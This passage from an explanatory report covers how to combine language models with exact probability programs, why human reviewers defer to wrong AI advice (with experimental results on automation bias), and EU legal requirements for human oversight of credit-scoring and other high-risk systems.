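A designer can also have the language model read the case and a separate program apply Bayes' rule. For the bank's fraud alert, the model would extract the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The program would then return 8.3%, regardless of how the case was worded, and compare that figure with the verification threshold.

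The program also carries forward any mistake in its inputs. If the model misreads the false-alarm rate as 1% instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio becomes 90 instead of 9, and the program reports a 48% chance of fraud, almost six times the correct figure.

Qiu and colleagues tested this division of labour on flight recommendations by asking each model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and having a program pick the flight that best fitted the ratings. This was generally more accurate than asking the model for a recommendation. The benefit varied in the follow-up by Tsvilodub and colleagues, where exact calculation added 9 points for one copy of Gemma and 2 for the other. Results were also mixed in Potash's tests, where combining a model's own answers by exact arithmetic improved the estimates for some models and worsened them for others.

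Testing belief and decision separately can show an operator which step is at fault. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with problems that have a known correct probability and a known best action. Each model states its belief in one prompt and makes decisions at nine thresholds in separate prompts. Suppose the true probability is 0.90 and the threshold for accepting a result is 0.95. If a model states 0.90 but accepts anyway, it has made a decision error, which a program that compared the stated probability with the threshold would prevent. If it states 0.98 and accepts, it has applied the threshold correctly to a wrong belief, and the program would accept too.

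Someone also has to decide what the program should represent. Qiu and colleagues had no exact program for the online shopping task because the range of possible preferences was too large to write down. *ANCHOR* (2026) automates part of this decision by using the language model to generate factors that might affect an outcome. Software then organises them into a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence between them. The network's initial probabilities still come from the language model, so any overconfidence in them enters the calculation. If the network leaves out a dependence between two sources, the program will count their shared evidence twice.

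Strict output formats don't prevent false inputs. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a system that combines a language model with a logical program, starts from the observation that "a well-formed formula may still assert an unsupported fact". It checks each statement from a source before the program may use it, and records which statements each conclusion depends on. If a statement later turns out to be false, an operator can find the conclusions that relied on it. But such a record can't reveal a hypothesis that nobody entered, such as the possibility that a customer was tricked into making a payment.

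### Human review

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an automated system's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust such a system too much and check its output too little. It makes human review weaker than it appears, because a reviewer who agrees without checking adds no evidence that the output is correct.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see the answers of Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing by declining.

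| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who didn't. Those with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

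Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is better than even. In the third experiment, participants with money at stake and no AI would have lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with the AI would have lost about 36 cents, because they gave a wrong answer to roughly three questions in four.

Money did make people more careful. In the third experiment, it reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of right answers among people with the AI from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. They relate their result to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors caused by following automated advice. They also cite Shaw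 and Nave (2026), who found that incentives did not eliminate over-reliance on a faulty AI.

These experiments don't measure whether AI advice helps people overall, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of them correctly, and it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right. The participants were members of the public answering film trivia for small sums, so a trained loan officer with a case file may behave differently.

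People deferred to the advice whether they had asked for it or it appeared automatically, so making the advice optional offers little protection. The results suggest that a bank could organise a review better by having the officer record a judgement before seeing the system's score. This would withhold the score from the officer just as blinding withholds a fact from a model, although none of the five experiments tested this approach.

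### Human review in EU law

Having an employee sign off on whatever a score implies may not be enough in law either. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. The bank decides whether to lend, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

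The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

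These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard. In the third and fourth experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, most of the deference remained despite reminders before every question that errors would cost money. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong matches and their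 errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but the pair will still miss 20% if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees.
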